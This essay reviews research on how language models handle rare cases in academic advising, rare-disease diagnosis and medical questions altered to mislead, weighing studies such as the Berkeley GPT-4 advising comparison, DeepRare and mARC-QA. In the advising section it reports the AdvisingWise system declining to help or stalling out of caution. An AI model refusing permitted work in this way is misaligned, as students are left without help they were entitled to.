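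Two students who wanted to put off a maths course got opposite answers. One was struggling and asked to take it in the summer to give it special attention. That student had already taken two summer classes, so the adviser was comfortable recommending withdrawal from the course. The other needed more credits and just wanted a "break" from maths. The adviser pushed that student to take the course in the autumn, and the student agreed. A rule about postponing maths that ignored students' reasons would have treated at least one of them badly.

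The comments also help explain why the three actions predicted lower grades. The advisers were more likely reaching students who were already in difficulty than doing harm, though the numbers alone fit either explanation. Advisers mostly told students to make an appointment because they had missed one or had never booked one, and sometimes because of a serious problem. One student was staying with friends and relatives while their mother looked for somewhere to live.

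Schechtman and colleagues sorted the stated reasons into 14 categories. Their table lists 241 reasons for significant actions other than recommending a schedule. Low engagement, which mainly means missed or unbooked appointments, accounts for 109. The other 132 fall into eleven categories, none with more than 26 entries. These categories include the choice of major, trouble in a course, a workload that was too heavy or too light, scholarship rules and thoughts of leaving. Personal circumstances, such as illness or family hardship, come up eight times.

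The researchers conclude from this long tail that adding a few more columns to the data would not improve an algorithm much. The evidence is thin in places, though, because comments were optional, few of them gave reasons, and only one researcher did the coding for this part of the analysis. That researcher counted a reason only when the adviser had stated it clearly, which guards against reading too much into the notes but leaves out anything advisers did not write down.

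### The remark about language models

The advisers in the study used risk-prediction software, and the logs date from 2016 to 2020. The study did not test a language model. The claim about language models is a single remark in the paper's discussion, where the researchers write that discretion is important in rare cases and that even the best models often struggle with them.

They support it by citing two papers, Kandpal and colleagues' 2022 study of trivia questions and a comparison of GPT-4 with human advisers at the University of California, Berkeley. The Georgia State data add no further evidence against language models.

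They are also better evidence about missing facts than about rare ones. Many students miss appointments, run short of money or struggle with maths, but the software lacked these facts about a particular student because nobody had entered them.

The long tail of reasons is a much stronger argument against a conventional risk score than against a language model. A score has a fixed set of inputs, and nobody will add one for something as rare as a father's disappointed ambitions. A language model can read a sentence about the father as easily as one about a test score. It could even read the advisers' comments, which would make much of the information in them available to the algorithm.

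Schechtman and colleagues also argue that advisers reason about causes in a way that current algorithms are not built to learn. One student wanted to drop economics after scoring 40% on the first exam. The adviser agreed because the student admitted to not having studied, now understood why it mattered, and had enough credits from school to stay on track. The paper's examples of systems that cannot reason like this are the risk software and Georgia State's earlier student-support chatbots. Somebody would have to test separately whether a current language model would make the same decision given the same facts.

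### What a chatbot could find out by asking

Some of what the advisers knew did not require a conversation. About half of the 241 reasons concern low engagement, failure to register, or unpaid bills. A university's booking, registration and payment systems could supply most of this information to a chatbot or an ordinary alert.

Other facts would probably come out if a chatbot asked a sensible open question. A student who wants to transfer to Georgia Tech has good reason to say so, and one who cannot walk far may well mention it when asked what would make a schedule difficult. The chatbot would then need the transfer rules, or the timetable and a campus map, which it could retrieve. It would have to ask, though, because a student may not realise that an adviser can do anything about the distance between classrooms.

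Starting the conversation may be harder. In the advisers' logs at Georgia State, students initiated fewer than one contact each over four years, while alerts, scheduled advising and other prompts led to more than 20. A chatbot that waited for questions would have missed most of these contacts. It could send the first message, but students do not always reply. At four of the other universities in the trial, students responded less than expected even to human advisers.

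Trust seems to matter most for learning embarrassing or painful facts, such as that a student has nowhere permanent to live, is in college mainly to please a father, or failed an exam because they didn't study. Schechtman and colleagues suggest that personal relationships may still be essential for learning such things. Students also have a practical reason to be careful with a chatbot, because a university that stores the conversations has a permanent record of their private troubles.

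Students may not always confide more in an adviser than in a chatbot. The EduLedger's *The Algorithm in the Advising Office* suggests that some may tell a chatbot late at night what they would never tell a member of staff, because no human seems to be listening. If the college then automatically reports what they wrote, they may learn to keep quiet. This is speculation in the trade press, and the Georgia State study had no chatbot to compare with its advisers. How much students would tell a chatbot may depend more on who else can read what they write than on how well it converses.

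## GPT-4 and human advisers at Berkeley, and later advising chatbots

*AI-Augmented Advising* (Lekan and Pardos, 2025), which Schechtman and colleagues cite on rare cases, compared GPT-4 with human advisers at the University of California, Berkeley. Both had to recommend a major, the main subject of an American degree, to students who had not yet chosen one.

### How the Berkeley study worked

The researchers recruited 33 first- and second-year students through their classes' Facebook and Reddit pages. The students filled in a short form with courses they had liked and disliked, their interests and strengths, careers they were considering and any questions for an adviser. They also gave their gender and ethnicity, and said whether a parent had worked in science or technology.

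GPT-4 received everything except those last three details. This was the June 2023 version, which newer models have long since replaced. Its prompt listed 111 majors with the codes of related departments, because full descriptions would have been too long for the model to take in. The model had to choose one major for each student, explain the choice and answer the student's questions.

Then 25 advisers did the same task. Each student had one adviser, and no adviser took more than two students. For 17 students, the adviser recommended a major before seeing GPT-4's choice. For the other 16, the adviser saw GPT-4's choice first.

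| | Adviser answered first | Adviser saw GPT-4's answer first | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 17 | 16 | 33 |
| Adviser and GPT-4 chose the same major | 5 (29%) | 6 (38%) | 11 (33%) |

The advisers also rated how helpful GPT-4's output was, giving an average of 4.0 out of 5 for the recommendations and explanations and 3.8 for the answers to students' questions.

Advisers agreed with GPT-4 somewhat more often when they saw its answer first, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.31). With so few students, the true effect could be anything from a fall of 24 percentage points to a rise of 40. The study therefore can't show whether GPT-4 swayed the advisers. If it did, the overall figure of 33% is too high, as Lekan and Pardos point out. They recommend at least 30 participants per group in future studies, but reliably detecting a difference this small would take about 500.

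### What agreement on a third of students means

With a sample this small, an agreement rate of 33% is compatible with a true rate from about 20% to 50%. For the 17 students whose advisers had not yet seen GPT-4's answer, the range is about 13% to 53%.

GPT-4's choice was not necessarily wrong when it differed from an adviser's. Many of the differences were small. One adviser chose mathematics where GPT-4 chose applied mathematics, and another chose environmental engineering science where GPT-4 chose environmental science. The advisers' high ratings suggest that they often thought GPT-4's choice was reasonable even when they had picked another. One wrote that bioengineering was a good recommendation that had "totally slipped my mind" because that adviser works with students in another part of the university.

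If many students have several suitable majors, two good advisers will often disagree too. The study did not measure how often, because only one adviser considered each student. If two advisers would have agreed on 35% of these students, GPT-4 agreed with the adviser about as often as a colleague would have, but if they would have agreed on 80%, it did so much less often. The 80% figure may be too high, given how often the magistrates in Harris County disagreed when they had just two options.

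GPT-4 also had only the majors' names and department codes, so its score may understate what it could have done. GPT-3.5, an older model, agreed with the adviser on nine students when the researchers gave it a short description of each major, and on five when they didn't. A current model could read the whole course catalogue.

Nobody checked what the students went on to study or whether they were happy with it. Lekan and Pardos chose the advisers' answers as their standard partly because students' interests change over time. That reason is sensible, but the choice leaves open whether the adviser or the model gave the better advice.

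### What the advisers criticised

Of the 33 written responses, 28 included something positive, and 16 praised how GPT-4 had used the details on the student's form.

In nine responses, advisers called GPT-4's advice reductive or said it lacked nuance. One adviser objected that it had ignored the value of an English degree after graduation. Two thought it favoured popular majors, and one of them noted that computer science at Berkeley has more applicants than places. The individual recommendations partly support the view that GPT-4 favoured popular majors. It chose computer science for ten students and the advisers chose it for three, although they recommended a joint programme in electrical engineering, computer science and business for another three.

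Three responses mentioned facts that the form had not asked about and that limit a student's choices, such as grades, year of study and whether a major has room. For example, changing major late can delay graduation.

The most important criticism for discretion is that GPT-4 told students what to do without asking them anything. Lekan and Pardos put nine responses in this category. Their conclusion describes all nine as calls for follow-up questions, but their more detailed account attributes that request to three advisers and also includes a request to list the pros and cons of each major.

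However, the researchers had told GPT-4 to recommend a major from the form, and neither it nor the advisers could question the student. The comments are good evidence that advisers value a conversation, but the study did not test whether GPT-4 would have conducted a useful one. Having everyone work from the same form also took away what may be a human adviser's main advantage.

### Unusual students in the Berkeley data

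Lekan and Pardos did not sort students into typical and unusual ones, so they have no separate result for rare cases. The nearest thing to evidence is their list of individual recommendations, in which the adviser chose a joint or interdisciplinary major, such as materials science with business, for seven students, and GPT-4 never did. GPT-4 would produce this pattern if it fell back on a familiar single subject when a student had an unusual mixture of interests.

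It is weak evidence, though. Nobody judged whose recommendation was better, and three of the seven were the same programme in electrical engineering, computer science and business, which suggests that those students were not very unusual. GPT-4 could also be less conventional than its tendency to recommend computer science suggests, since one adviser welcomed its recommendation of a lesser-known field.

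The researchers also gave GPT-4 each student's gender, ethnicity and parents' line of work. This changed its choice for 10 of the 33 students but left its agreement with advisers at 33%. For one African-American woman, GPT-4 switched from history to African American studies, while her adviser had chosen political science. Relying on what is common in a group could produce this kind of switch, and would be a poor way to treat an individual. But this is one student, and some of the ten changes may be random, since a model can give different answers to the same question.

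The study therefore doesn't support the remark by Schechtman and colleagues that even state-of-the-art models often struggle with rare cases "in advising contexts specifically". It did not identify any rare cases or measure whether advisers handle them better, and it used GPT-4, which was about two years old when Schechtman and colleagues wrote. Lekan and Pardos (2024) had called GPT-4 "state-of-the-art" when they presented the first version of the study in February 2024.

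Jiang, Haroon and colleagues (2025) also read too much into the 33% figure. In *AdvisingWise*, they cite it as a sign that general-purpose models cannot yet replicate expert judgement, but that conclusion would require knowing how often experts replicate one another's judgements. The Berkeley study does show that advisers found GPT-4's suggestions useful in 2023, even though they would often have chosen a different major.

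### Newer advising systems

Newer systems can do several things that the Berkeley advisers found missing. AdvisingWise (later renamed AdvisorX), built at Tufts University by Jiang and colleagues, can ask students for more information. *SmartCourse* (Mi, Yu and Zhao, 2025) gave a model the student's transcript and degree plan. *Aurora* (Lugones, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) added a program that enforces course rules. *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (Hosen, 2025) trained a small model on thousands of conversations about studying abroad.

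| System | Language model | Test questions | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvisingWise | GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | 20, written by another AI model | 16 of 19 marked answers were accurate |
| SmartCourse | Llama 3.1 8B | 25, all about one student | 78% of recommended courses met a requirement or repeated one with a low grade |
| Aurora | A DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters | 20, about simulated students | Similarity to reference answers of 0.93, against 0.68 for the model alone |
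| Hosen's adviser | Mistral 7B | 50, written by another AI model | Worse than the same model without the extra training |

None of these models was among the strongest available when the researchers published, and three of the four systems used very small models. So the results are a poor guide to what the leading models of late 2026 can do.

AdvisingWise answers questions from master's students in computer science. It first extracts facts about the student, such as courses already taken, and rewrites the question so that it makes sense on its own. Then, in up to four rounds, it searches the university's documents, the course database or the web, or asks the student for missing details. It drafts an answer with its sources and a note to the adviser about anything it couldn't establish. The adviser approves or edits the draft before the student sees it.

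The main test of its accuracy used questions that could be answered without knowing anything about the student, and it did not cover the follow-up questions. Jiang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 3.7 write 100 of these questions, then drew 20 at random, giving more weight to common topics and to questions with a clear answer in the handbook. One expert marked the answers but could not judge one of them. Of the other 19, 16 were right, which is compatible with a true rate of about 62% to 94% even for questions like these.

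Only two of the 20 questions had no answer in the handbook. The system's response to one got full marks. Its response to the other got two out of five because it included misleading information, although it also expressed uncertainty. Jiang and colleagues attribute the system's low scores to caution. That fits the other two poor answers, in which the system declined to help or said only that the handbook gave no explicit guidance, but not the misleading one.

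*SmartCourse* shows how much a model needs the student's record. When Mi and colleagues withheld the degree plan, the share of useful recommendations fell from 78% to 19%. Given only the question, the model hardly ever named a course. But their scoring accepts only courses in the standard degree plan and repeats of courses with low grades. Any other good suggestion therefore counts as a mistake, and students with unusual aims are the most likely to need one.

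Aurora uses its language model only to put its recommendations into words. Before that, a database removes courses that the student has taken or that don't belong to the degree, and a separate program then checks prerequisites, credit limits and the terms in which each course runs. On average, about four in five of the courses Aurora recommended were also in the reference answers written by two senior students. The same model on its own scored close to zero, but it didn't have the course catalogue, so the comparison mostly shows the value of giving a model the catalogue and checking the rules.

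This design makes it hard for the system to break a rule, but leaves no room for a common use of discretion. An adviser who knows that a student learned programming at work might ask the department to waive the introductory course. Aurora would keep blocking the advanced course until somebody entered the waiver in its data. One test question asked what to do if a class is difficult. Lugones and colleagues treated it as out of scope, so declining to answer counted as correct. Trouble in a course was one reason Georgia State's advisers gave for stepping in.

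By contrast, a system at Old Dominion University leaves nearly all the scheduling to GPT-4o-mini. Kuzlu, Jovanovic and Smith, in *A Large Language Model-Based Academic Advising Assistant for Engineering Technology Students*, plan to add a program that checks the rules. They describe how the system works but do not report a test of its advice.

### When the training examples are wrong

Using advising conversations to teach a model about unusual situations can go wrong, as Hosen's results show. An older Google model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, wrote all the conversations Hosen used, and nobody checked whether its answers were true. Hosen trained Mistral 7B on 2,274 of them and kept the rest for testing.

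In a blind comparison on 50 new questions, a judge model then rated the original better on 46% and the trained version better on 18%, with the rest tied. Hosen checked the most sensitive disagreements against official sources and found four confident errors in the trained version's answers and none in the original's. The check was not exhaustive, so the original may have made mistakes elsewhere.

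In one error, the trained model wrote that international students in Australia qualify for Medicare, the public health scheme, after six months. They generally do not, and their visas require them to hold special health cover. A student who relied on the model's answer could break their visa conditions.

The training conversations contained errors of the same kinds. In a sample of 40 answers, between 28% and 40% had at least one factual error, depending on how strictly the judge counted. Some of the errors arose because Hosen had produced the questions by filling templates with random combinations of countries, universities and degrees. One question was about a master's in data science at Harvard Medical School, which has no such programme, and Gemini made up entry requirements for it. The right response to an odd combination is often to notice that something is wrong, but examples like this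 one train a model to answer as if the case were routine.

The trained model nevertheless scored higher on automatic measures of similarity to the reference answers, because Gemini had written those too. Aurora's main result is also a similarity score. Its reference answers came from people, so they are less likely to share a model's mistakes, but a degree plan with one ineligible course can still closely resemble a correct one.

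### Exceptions to college rules

Most of these tests cover what the rules are, but advisers mainly need discretion when a student may have grounds for an exception. Five of the 20 questions for AdvisingWise were about transferring credit. Two of them had explicit answers in the handbook, and the other three required the system to piece together more general or scattered information. Visas and immigration made up about a tenth of the topics in a sample of Hosen's conversations. None of the four evaluations reports a question about whether to waive a rule, or about a student who had fallen behind because of illness. Lugones and colleagues list institutional exceptions as future work.

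Of the 2026 evaluations, *Unjamming Deferrals* comes closest to testing discretionary judgement. It tested JAMN Bot, a chatbot that advises students on postponing an exam. Postponement is an exception to the timetable, and illness is a common reason for requesting it. But the chatbot gives guidance on the policy, so the test did not measure how well a model would decide a doubtful request. The chatbot did best on clearly structured policy but had difficulty with questions outside its scope. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored lower than Llama 3.3 70B, a much smaller model, because the marking rewarded following instructions and keeping to the supplied documents more than general ability. The ranking therefore does little to predict which model would judge an unusual request better.

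Another system, *Carolina Guide* (2026), found relevant policy text for 98.9% of its test questions. This helps an adviser who has to search several websites for a rule, but somebody still has to decide when to depart from it.

In a user study at Tufts, Jiang and colleagues showed eight advisers how AdvisingWise handled four questions. Seven were willing to let it deal with a simple question about credit for a work placement. Another question was whether a student could switch a course from audit (attending without credit) to credit after the term had started. The handbook did not cover this, and the system stated that in its reply. Five of the eight were willing to delegate such questions to it. The reply was probably the right one, but the student would still need a person to decide.

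The advisers were more reluctant about a student who had received a C+ in a required course, which could affect whether the student finished the programme. One said the first step should be to find out whether the student was all right, since illness or stress might have caused the grade. Another wanted the system to ask more about the work placement, such as how long it had lasted and whether it was paid. The answers would help to distinguish cases that must be refused from those where a person might find a way round the rule. None of these evaluations measured whether a system could recognise that an exception may be possible, which is a large part of handling rare cases.

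Two of the advisers also doubted that the system would do as well with undergraduates. The rules for a master's in computer science are fairly standard, but undergraduates bring a wider range of personal questions. Some older evidence supports this concern. Jiang and colleagues report that Akiba and Fraboni tried ChatGPT on a small set of advising questions and found it strong on general ones but less accurate on individual ones.

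A search found no 2026 test of leading models on real advising cases or on exceptions to college policy, which is the main gap in the evidence on advising. *The Personalization Paradox* (2025) cites a review that found only 67 relevant papers on chatbots or AI in academic advising from 1984 to 2023. Models have improved so much since the Berkeley study that its results can't show how well a current model would do. Their progress on mathematics and programming can't show this either, because those tasks usually have answers that someone can check.

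A better test could use the records many universities keep of students' petitions, for instance to withdraw from a course late because of illness or to count a course from another college. Researchers could remove the names and ask two advisers and a current model to decide each petition independently. All three would need to be able to question someone who knew the full story, because otherwise the test would again fail to show how they handle missing facts. The researchers could then compare the model with each adviser, and the advisers with each other, separately for routine and unusual petitions.

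## Diagnosing rare diseases

Rare diseases are the strongest test of the claim that language models fail on rare cases, because doctors seldom see these diseases but researchers have described them at length. A disease usually counts as rare if it affects fewer than one person in 2,000. More than 7,000 diseases meet that definition, and together they affect over 300 million people. *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that patients often wait more than five years for a diagnosis, so the human standard is not especially high.

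A doctor who already suspects a rare disease can look it up in a public database. It is harder to identify the disease from the patient's symptoms, a step that a trivia question about a named person does not require. Many rare diseases also appear as an unusual combination of ordinary symptoms, so tests of rare-disease diagnosis cover the first two kinds of rare case together. In most of these tests, the model produces a ranked list of possible diagnoses (a differential diagnosis), and the score is how often the right disease comes first or in the top five or ten.

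### Failures on hospital records and lists of symptoms

*MIMIC-RD* (Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) started with the hospital records of 1,000 American patients. A program picked out possible mentions of rare diseases, and four medical students checked them, which left 145 patients. The program then listed the other findings in each patient's discharge summary, about 128 on average. Given that list, five open models each had to name the ten most likely rare diseases. The best, Llama 3.3 70B, missed 60% of the diseases, and the worst, Mixtral, missed 77%.

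These models were well behind the leading ones even when the paper appeared, and no doctors tried the same task. The lists were also a strange way to present a patient, because a discharge summary covers everything that happened during a hospital stay, and many of the 128 findings probably had nothing to do with the rare disease. Eiz AlDin and colleagues argue that the models had the information they needed, because the lists typically included at least one finding associated with the disease. But one finding is weak evidence, since by their count a single finding can fit more than 1,000 rare diseases.

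Older software can also beat a language model at this task. Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, reduced 5,213 published cases of genetic disease to each patient's age, sex and symptoms. They gave these to seven language models and to Exomiser, a program that many diagnostic laboratories use to match patients with diseases. Exomiser ranked the right disease first in 35.5% of cases, and the best language model, OpenAI's o1-preview, did so in 23.6%. However, Exomiser used a database of diseases, while the language models relied only on what they had learned in training.

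### A strict test of listing alternatives

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 vignettes from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work, and combined their scores into a measure called PrIME-LLM. The newest models included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The researchers did not choose the vignettes for rarity, but listing alternative diagnoses is how a doctor keeps a rare disease in mind until the test results arrive.

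All the models reached a correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time once they had all the relevant information, according to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study. When asked earlier which diseases were possible, they often failed more than 80% of the time.

The second figure depends heavily on how answers were marked. Each question asked for every option that applied, and a model passed only if it chose all of those and no others. Suppose a question lists ten diseases and a model judges each one correctly 85% of the time. It will get all ten right, and so pass, only about 20% of the time (0.85^10).

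Other figures in the paper are much more favorable to the models. Their average accuracy was between 81% and 90%, and in a regression it was only about 21 percentage points lower on the lists of alternatives than on final diagnoses. These figures presumably include partial credit, since the pass rates imply a gap of around 70 points.

Rao and colleagues also turned off web search and left optional reasoning settings off, which may have kept many of the models from performing at their best. They conclude that models settle on one answer too early, whereas clinicians keep several possibilities open. In Mass General Brigham's announcement, the researcher Marc Succi linked differential diagnosis to an "art of medicine" that AI cannot currently replicate. But the study did not test clinicians, many of whom might also have failed under such strict marking.

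### How o1 compared with physicians

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) compared a model with doctors in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, published in *Science*. They first gave o1-preview 143 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published between 2021 and 2024. Researchers have tested diagnostic software on this series since the 1950s. The model listed the correct diagnosis in 78.3% of cases and ranked it first in 52%. On 101 of the cases, o1-preview was more accurate than physicians in an earlier study.

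Some of the diagnoses were obscure. An earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), describes a patient with Langerhans-cell histiocytosis, a rare disorder in which certain immune cells build up, in this case in the lungs and liver. GPT-4 had missed the diagnosis entirely, while o1-preview ranked it first. In another case, an infection with the bacterium *Erysipelothrix rhusiopathiae*, o1-preview ranked anthrax first and the correct infection third. It still received full marks because its list included the exact diagnosis.

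The researchers then used the records of 76 randomly selected patients at a Boston emergency department. The full o1 model and two senior physicians read the same text at three stages and listed up to five diagnoses each time. Two other physicians graded the lists and could rarely tell which came from a model.

| Exact or very close diagnosis in the list | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
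| On arrival, after a nurse's assessment | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model did best relative to the physicians when patients had just arrived and the least information was available. But the comparison included only two physicians, both specialists in internal medicine, who worked from notes without seeing the patients. Because the patients were selected at random, few are likely to have had a rare disease. The published cases are therefore better evidence about rare diseases than this part of the study, which is good evidence about ordinary emergency patients.

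In one test, however, Brodeur and colleagues found that o1-preview was not significantly better than GPT-4 or the doctors at listing the dangerous diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. It typically listed 92% of them in the 18 teaching cases used.

### Systems that search for rare diseases

DeepRare, the system built by Zhao and colleagues, adds search to a language model. The model turns a patient's notes into standard medical terms, then looks for relevant papers, guidelines and similar cases. It proposes diagnoses and searches again for evidence for and against each. If the evidence supports none of them, it collects more information.

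DeepRare ranked the right disease first 57.2% of the time on average across the public test sets. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model without these tools, did so 33.4% of the time.

The researchers also compared DeepRare with five physicians on 163 patients from Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai. Each physician had at least ten years' experience of rare diseases.

| | DeepRare | Physicians' average |
|---|---|---|
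| Right disease first | 64.4% | 54.6% |
| Right disease in the top five | 78.5% | 65.6% |

The physicians could use search engines and reference books, but not AI. Both the physicians and the AI worked from a list of standard terms taken from the outpatient notes, so the physicians could not examine or question the patients. The researchers dropped 37 of the original 200 cases because physicians considered the information inadequate. Excluding these cases made the test a fairer comparison of reasoning, but it removed the patients for whom asking another question would have mattered most.

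Ten specialists who reviewed 180 cases gave DeepRare's references a score of 95.4%, according to *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026). This figure is easy to mistake for the system's diagnostic accuracy.

A later system, liteOdyssey, relies on a written procedure. Nguyen, Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases*, started with an account of how experts work through a case and had a model follow it on 50 practice cases. A second model identified where the reasoning had gone wrong, and clinicians decided which corrections to add. Near the end of the procedure, the model has to compare its favoured diagnosis with rarer diseases that fit the symptoms more specifically, which counters the tendency to give the familiar answer.

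| Share of cases with the right disease first | Model | Alone | With procedure and tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 370 published cases (LIRICAL) | GPT-5.4 | 35.1% | 58.6% |
| 873 published cases (PhenoPacket Store) | GPT-5.4 | 22.9% | 59.6% |
| The poorly indexed diseases among those 873 | GPT-5.4 | 10.7% | 60.7% |
| 515 patients of the Undiagnosed Diseases Network | GPT-5.3 | 16.7% | 20.4% |

The poorly indexed diseases are those the researchers could not match to an entry in Orphanet, a standard database of rare diseases, often because doctors had described them only recently. GPT-5.4 could produce very little information about them from memory, but once it could search, it did as well on them as on the others. Accuracy rose just as much on the 679 diseases that were not among the practice cases, so the procedure did more than teach the model the answers to those cases.

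Even a small open model, which uses only 3 billion of its parameters at a time, reached 57.2% on the PhenoPacket Store cases with the same procedure and tools. A hospital that can't send patients' records to an outside company might therefore be able to run a useful system itself. The small model did much worse on the LIRICAL cases, at 40.3%, and it sometimes got stuck repeating steps without reaching an answer.

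The least encouraging results, in the last row of the table, are for patients in the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, an American programme for people whose illness remains unexplained after the usual investigations. The procedure and tools, which the researchers had adapted for these patients, raised accuracy by less than four percentage points.

### Why the results differ so much

Newer models are part of the explanation. On 70 of the *New England Journal* cases, GPT-4 listed the exact or a very close diagnosis 72.9% of the time and o1-preview 88.6%. But a newer model does not necessarily remember rare diseases much better. Without tools, GPT-5.4 scored 22.9% on PhenoPacket Store cases, while o1-preview had scored 23.6% in the study by Reese and colleagues, which drew on the same collection. These scores suggest that a stronger model still benefits from looking things up, but they do not show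 that progress has stopped, because the samples and marking rules differed and Nguyen and colleagues had deliberately included many poorly indexed diseases. Developers have since replaced GPT-5.4 too, so its score may already be out of date.

Search made the largest difference on published cases. With it, the accuracy of the same model on poorly indexed diseases rose almost sixfold.

Accuracy also depends on how the case is written up. o1-preview ranked the right disease first in 52% of the *New England Journal* cases, but in only 23.6% of the cases that Reese and colleagues had reduced to lists of symptoms. Some of this gap arises because the diseases were different and the journal cases were marked more leniently. But a journal article is a clinician's account of what happened, in order and with the relevant test results, while a list of symptoms gives little idea of how the illness developed.

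Hospital records pose the opposite problem, because they contain so much irrelevant information. DeepRare ranked the right disease first in 78% of one set of 40 cases from research papers, but in 29% of 1,875 cases from hospital records like those in MIMIC-RD. Zhao and colleagues reported in the first version of their paper that a DeepSeek model with ordinary web search did so in 20% of the hospital cases. *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (2025) argues that tests based on tidy lists of symptoms make models look better than they would be in a clinic. It also points out that such lists leave out useful clues, so tidying up a case can make a model more accurate or less.

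The emergency records in the *Science* study were untidy, but they contained clinicians' judgements. The nurse's notes on arrival included a presumptive diagnosis, and by admission the file also held the doctors' assessment and plan. Some of o1's 81.6% accuracy at that stage probably came from these judgements, so the figure does not measure how well the model diagnoses on its own. The comparison with the two physicians is still fair because they had the same advantage.

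A model might do worse if it had to collect the information itself. *Rare Disease Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models at Scale* (2025) tested GPT-4o on simulated conversations in which a doctor, not the model, takes a patient's history before any laboratory tests. GPT-4o included the right disease in its top five diagnoses 56.8% of the time.

### Cases the model may have read before

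Many test cases come from published reports that may be in a model's training data. The model could then reproduce the published diagnosis instead of working it out from the case, and its score would overstate its diagnostic ability.

Brodeur and colleagues checked whether o1-preview was recalling cases from its training text by comparing cases from before and after October 2023, when that text ended. The model listed the right diagnosis in 79.8% of the earlier cases and 73.5% of the later ones. The difference could easily be due to chance, but these percentages imply only 34 later cases, so the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 23 percentage points to a rise of 10. Even so, the model was right in 25 of those 34 cases, which are unlikely to have been in its training text, so memory can't explain most of its success.

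Another test used six older cases that have never been made public. The median score was 97% for o1-preview and 74% for physicians using their usual reference materials. With only six cases, the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

Search can also leak the answer, because a system that looks through the medical literature may find the report from which the researchers took the test case. Matching a patient to their own case report is much easier than diagnosing them. Private hospital records carry less of this risk, so DeepRare's lead over the five physicians is more convincing because the comparison used records from the researchers' own hospital.

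### Suspecting a rare disease in the first place

Most of these tests make it obvious that the case is unusual. Eiz AlDin and colleagues asked the models specifically for rare diseases, and DeepRare is designed to look only for these. A family doctor, by contrast, has to notice the one patient with a rare disease among many whose tiredness or joint pain has an ordinary cause.

A system that is good at naming rare diseases could still do badly at diagnosing them. Suppose 20,000 people see their doctors about tiredness and 10 of them have a particular rare disease. A system that flags 9 of those 10, but also wrongly flags 1% of the others, will produce about 200 false alarms. Only about one in 23 of the people it flags will have the disease, and the rest may go through worrying and expensive tests. Meehl's experts made the same mistake when they saw too many "broken legs", or exceptions to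 a statistical prediction.

The 76 random emergency patients are the closest thing here to a test of whether o1 can tell rare diseases from common ones, but they are too few to measure how well it does so.

### Rare diseases and unusual patients

There is now fairly strong evidence that rarity alone does not prevent a language model from handling the first kind of rare case, where the facts seldom appear in the training text. A model that can search does well on diseases that its training barely covered, at least when someone has described the patient clearly. On the Shanghai cases, such a system did better than experienced specialists.

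Unusual combinations of symptoms remain harder to diagnose. In MIMIC-RD, the models tended to succeed when a patient's symptoms closely matched the published description of the disease and to fail when the match was loose. Nguyen and colleagues describe many patients of the Undiagnosed Diseases Network as having atypical illnesses that affect several parts of the body. Search helped much less with these patients. It finds the usual description of a disease, which helps little when the patient does not fit that description.

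The network's experts have a perfect record on the 515 patients because the group included only people the network had eventually diagnosed. The experts could also examine the patients and order more tests, whereas liteOdyssey works mainly from a description of the symptoms. The comparison therefore doesn't show that human experts handle these patients far better.

More information can greatly improve diagnosis. When Zhao and colleagues gave DeepRare genetic sequencing results for 168 patients in Shanghai, the share with the right disease ranked first rose from 39.9% to 69.1%, so for many of these patients the system had been missing a laboratory result. Exomiser, given the same kind of data, reached 55.9%.

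### Choosing a treatment

A correct diagnosis often does not settle what to do next. Fewer than 5% of rare diseases have a treatment approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, according to *ChatGPT in precision medicine*. For the others, a doctor may have to choose between a drug approved for a different illness, an experimental treatment and symptom relief. If only a few dozen people have ever had the disease, there may be no good trial to guide the choice.

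Models can do well at deciding what to do next. In the *Science* study, o1-preview's median score on five such cases was 89%, compared with 34% for physicians using their usual resources and 41% for physicians who could also use GPT-4. But 25 experts helped agree on how to mark those cases, and there may be no such agreement for a very rare disease. Peter Brodeur pointed out in eWeek's *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases* that a model can name the right disease but propose tests that would do more harm than good.

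The choice also depends on what the patient wants. One person might accept a dangerous transplant for the chance of living ten years longer, while another with the same disease and the same odds would rather spend their remaining time at home. A doctor or a model can explain the odds to both patients, but neither patient can make the choice from the diagnosis alone.

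## Medical advice when one detail changes the right answer

A patient who takes blood thinners and becomes drowsy usually needs a brain scan, because the medicine makes bleeding in the brain more likely. Sometimes one more fact makes the usual answer wrong, as the broken leg does in Meehl's cinema example. Searching for documents helps little with this third kind of rare case, because the model already has all the facts and they are all familiar. It has to give one of them more weight than the rest.

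Researchers test this by changing a detail in medical questions so that the usual answer is wrong. A model that fails may have recalled the familiar pattern and overlooked the changed detail, or the altered question may not have a single right answer. Doctors' scores on the same questions help distinguish these explanations, but few studies collected them.

### Questions written to mislead

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduces mARC-QA, a set of 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. One question starts with the drowsy patient on blood thinners, for whom the familiar answer is a CT scan of the head, but adds that the patient has anencephaly, which the question treats as having no brain at all. A brain bleed is therefore impossible, and the right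 answer is to obtain more clinical information. GPT-4o's answer still treated a bleed as possible.

In another question, a doubtful blood pressure reading comes from an amputated limb. OpenAI's o1 gave the usual advice to measure again and suggested doing so on the patient's forehead, with a special cuff that does not exist.

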